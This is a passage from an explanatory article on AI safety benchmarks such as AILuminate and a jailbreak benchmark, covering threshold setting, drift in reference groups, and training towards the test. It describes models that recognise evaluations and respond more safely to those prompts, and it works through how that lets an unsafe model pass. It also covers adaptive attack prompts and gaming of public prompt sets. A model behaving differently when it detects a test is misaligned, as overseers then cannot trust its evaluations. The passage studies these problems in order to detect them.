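| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 15.7 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Safe group improves | 9.2 | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| Unsafe group becomes subtler | 14.0 | 15.9% | 24% |
| Both | 8.8 | 3.0% | 24% |

If only the safe group improves, the old threshold passes the same share of unsafe systems as before and fails almost no safe ones. A stricter threshold would catch more unsafe systems while still failing few safe ones. If the unsafe group becomes subtler, the old threshold passes three times as many unsafe systems as before. Evaluators should therefore look for new kinds of unsafe model at least as often as they update the safe group.

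AILuminate's reference changes with the industry. Ghosh and colleagues expect it to improve over time, which would raise the standard for everyone. If the reference score fell from 10% to 5%, the ratio of a system's 12% score to the reference would rise from 1.2 to 2.4, and its grade would drop from Good to Fair. Companies that publish a result from a replaced version of the benchmark must declare the result "obsolete" and unsuitable for safety decisions.

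### Fixed or renewed groups?

The advantage of fixed reference groups is that a pass keeps the same meaning, so a developer can plan for a known threshold and a regulator can compare this year's models with last year's. The new threshold of 9.2 would fail 58% of the original safe group. If the harm those systems caused was tolerable when evaluators labelled them safe, the arrival of better systems doesn't change that.

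Updating the reference groups encourages developers to keep improving. If everyone can now build a chatbot that responds unsafely to only 5% of the test prompts, it is reasonable to ask why a new one does so for 12%. But updating the groups can also make the standard more lenient. If competition led developers to weaken their safeguards and the safe group's mean rose to 15, with the same standard deviation of 4, *c* would rise to 19.3. A system that failed before could then pass because its competitors had become less safe.

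Renewing the groups also adds noise. With ten systems in each group, *c* has a standard error of 1.9 points, so two thresholds from separate samples could differ by 5 points even if nothing had changed.

Results are hardest to interpret when the test changes at the same time as the models. Attacks raised the violation rate by 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark, but by only 7.6 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller increase isn't direct evidence of safer models, because the systems, prompts, attacks and evaluator were all different. Among the three accessible systems the increase was still about 21 points, so the increase among the five larger ones must have averaged about zero.

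Evaluators can separate these changes by keeping some old models and running them on every new version of the test. This is easier with models than with patients, because a stored model doesn't age. AILuminate version 1.0 includes something similar. MLCommons tested OLMo, an older model with less safety training, as a control to show how difficult the benchmark was. If the old models' mean changes from M to M′ and their standard deviation from s to s′, a threshold T on the old test corresponds to

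T′ = M′ + (s′/s)(T − M)

on the new one. For example, if the original safe group had a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 6 on a harder test, the threshold of 15.7 would become 16 + 1.5 × 5.7, or 24.6. It would be just as strict as before, despite the higher number.

This adjustment assumes that the new test is harder by a similar amount for every kind of model. That assumption fails badly in the jailbreak results, where an adjustment based only on the small accessible systems would add about 21 points for the attacks, although the larger systems needed almost none. The old models therefore have to span several sizes and come from several developers. They also have to remain available, which is easier with open weights than with a commercial service.

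For pass-fail decisions, it is probably best to use a fixed threshold that evaluators tighten at announced intervals and never loosen merely because other systems have got worse. They can separately publish how each system compares with the current best models, as information for buyers. AILuminate's 0.1% cutoff usefully limits how strict the comparison can become. If the reference score fell to 0.05%, a system at 0.1% would have twice the reference score but still earn an Excellent.

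### Training towards the test

A developer can lower a model's score without making the model much safer. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 30% of the secret prompts, and its developer then trains it on the public practice prompts until it refuses anything resembling them. If 60% of the secret prompts resemble the practice prompts, the model's score drops to 12% and it passes. If users' harmful requests rarely look like the practice prompts, the model is about as dangerous as before.

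MLCommons tries to prevent this by keeping its official prompts and its evaluator secret. Ghosh and colleagues also discourage techniques that raise scores without improving safety to match, such as studying the hazard categories and training a model to refuse questions on those topics. Companies that break the rules can be permanently banned. But some of the checks are periodic declarations by the developers themselves, and it may be hard to tell training for the test from ordinary safety training, since both teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

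The jailbreak benchmark is more exposed because its 264 original prompts come from the public practice set. Maple and colleagues keep the attacks secret for now and plan to switch to secret prompts. They point out that developers can train against any open prompt and optimise against any open evaluator. They let authorised reviewers see the evidence because secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

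A system's grade on a fixed set of prompts is also a poor guide to how well it would resist a determined attacker. In a 2025 study for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval used software to repeatedly improve attack prompts against an unchanged system. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. A model trained to resist last year's attacks may earn a much better grade and still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

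Some models may learn to recognise the style of an attack instead of the harmful request inside it. Three of the five larger systems in the 2026 jailbreak test (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses when the prompts contained an attack. Maple and colleagues can't say why. The models may have detected the attacks, failed to understand the altered prompts, or given answers the evaluator couldn't decode.

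Evaluators could narrow down why a model appears safe by putting harmless requests into the same attack formats. If the model refuses a disguised request for a cake recipe, it is reacting to the disguise. If it answers with nonsense, it has failed to interpret the request, and a successor that can interpret it may be less safe. Ghosh and colleagues saw something similar in a pilot test with images, where some open models seemed "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. Evaluators should also check that a model is still useful, since one that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

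### Models that recognise the test

A model can also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. This may explain two results described earlier, though neither study proves it: the sharp drop in risky responses from glm-4.7 to glm-5, and one ChatGPT mode's much lower anxiety score when it got the whole questionnaire at once.

Detecting tests can lower an unsafe model's score enough for it to pass. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 30% of harmful requests in ordinary use, but to none that it detects as a test. If it detects a share *r* of the test prompts, its rate of unsafe responses on the test is 30 × (1 − *r*)%. That rate falls below the 15.7% threshold once the model detects about 48% of the prompts.

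Now suppose every model in the running example learns to recognise half of the prompts and respond safely to those. The unsafe group's mean falls to 15 and its standard deviation to 5, so 56% of unsafe systems pass at the old threshold. The safe group's mean falls to 5 and its standard deviation to 2, as they did when developers had made their models safer. An evaluator who looked only at the safe group's scores couldn't tell whether the models had become safer or had learned to recognise the prompts.

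Renewing both groups would lower the cutoff *c* to 7.9 and return both error rates to their original 7.7%. But this works only if the reference models recognise the test about as often as the candidates do. If only the safe group is renewed, and the unsafe group consists of older models that never recognise the test, *c* is 9.2. A new unsafe model that recognises 70% of the prompts would then score 9 and pass.

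Even a correctly renewed threshold can't show how a model behaves in use. In this example, a system that gives unsafe responses to 5% of the test prompts gives them to 10% of real requests. Any estimate of harm based on its score, like the injury calculation at the beginning, would be half the true figure.

The most direct way to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is to make the same requests in prompts that look more or less like one. If a model responds unsafely to 4% of requests in the usual format and 12% of the same requests in realistic conversations, the format is affecting its behaviour. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the 8-point difference would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points. A small difference would be less informative, because the model might recognise both versions as tests.
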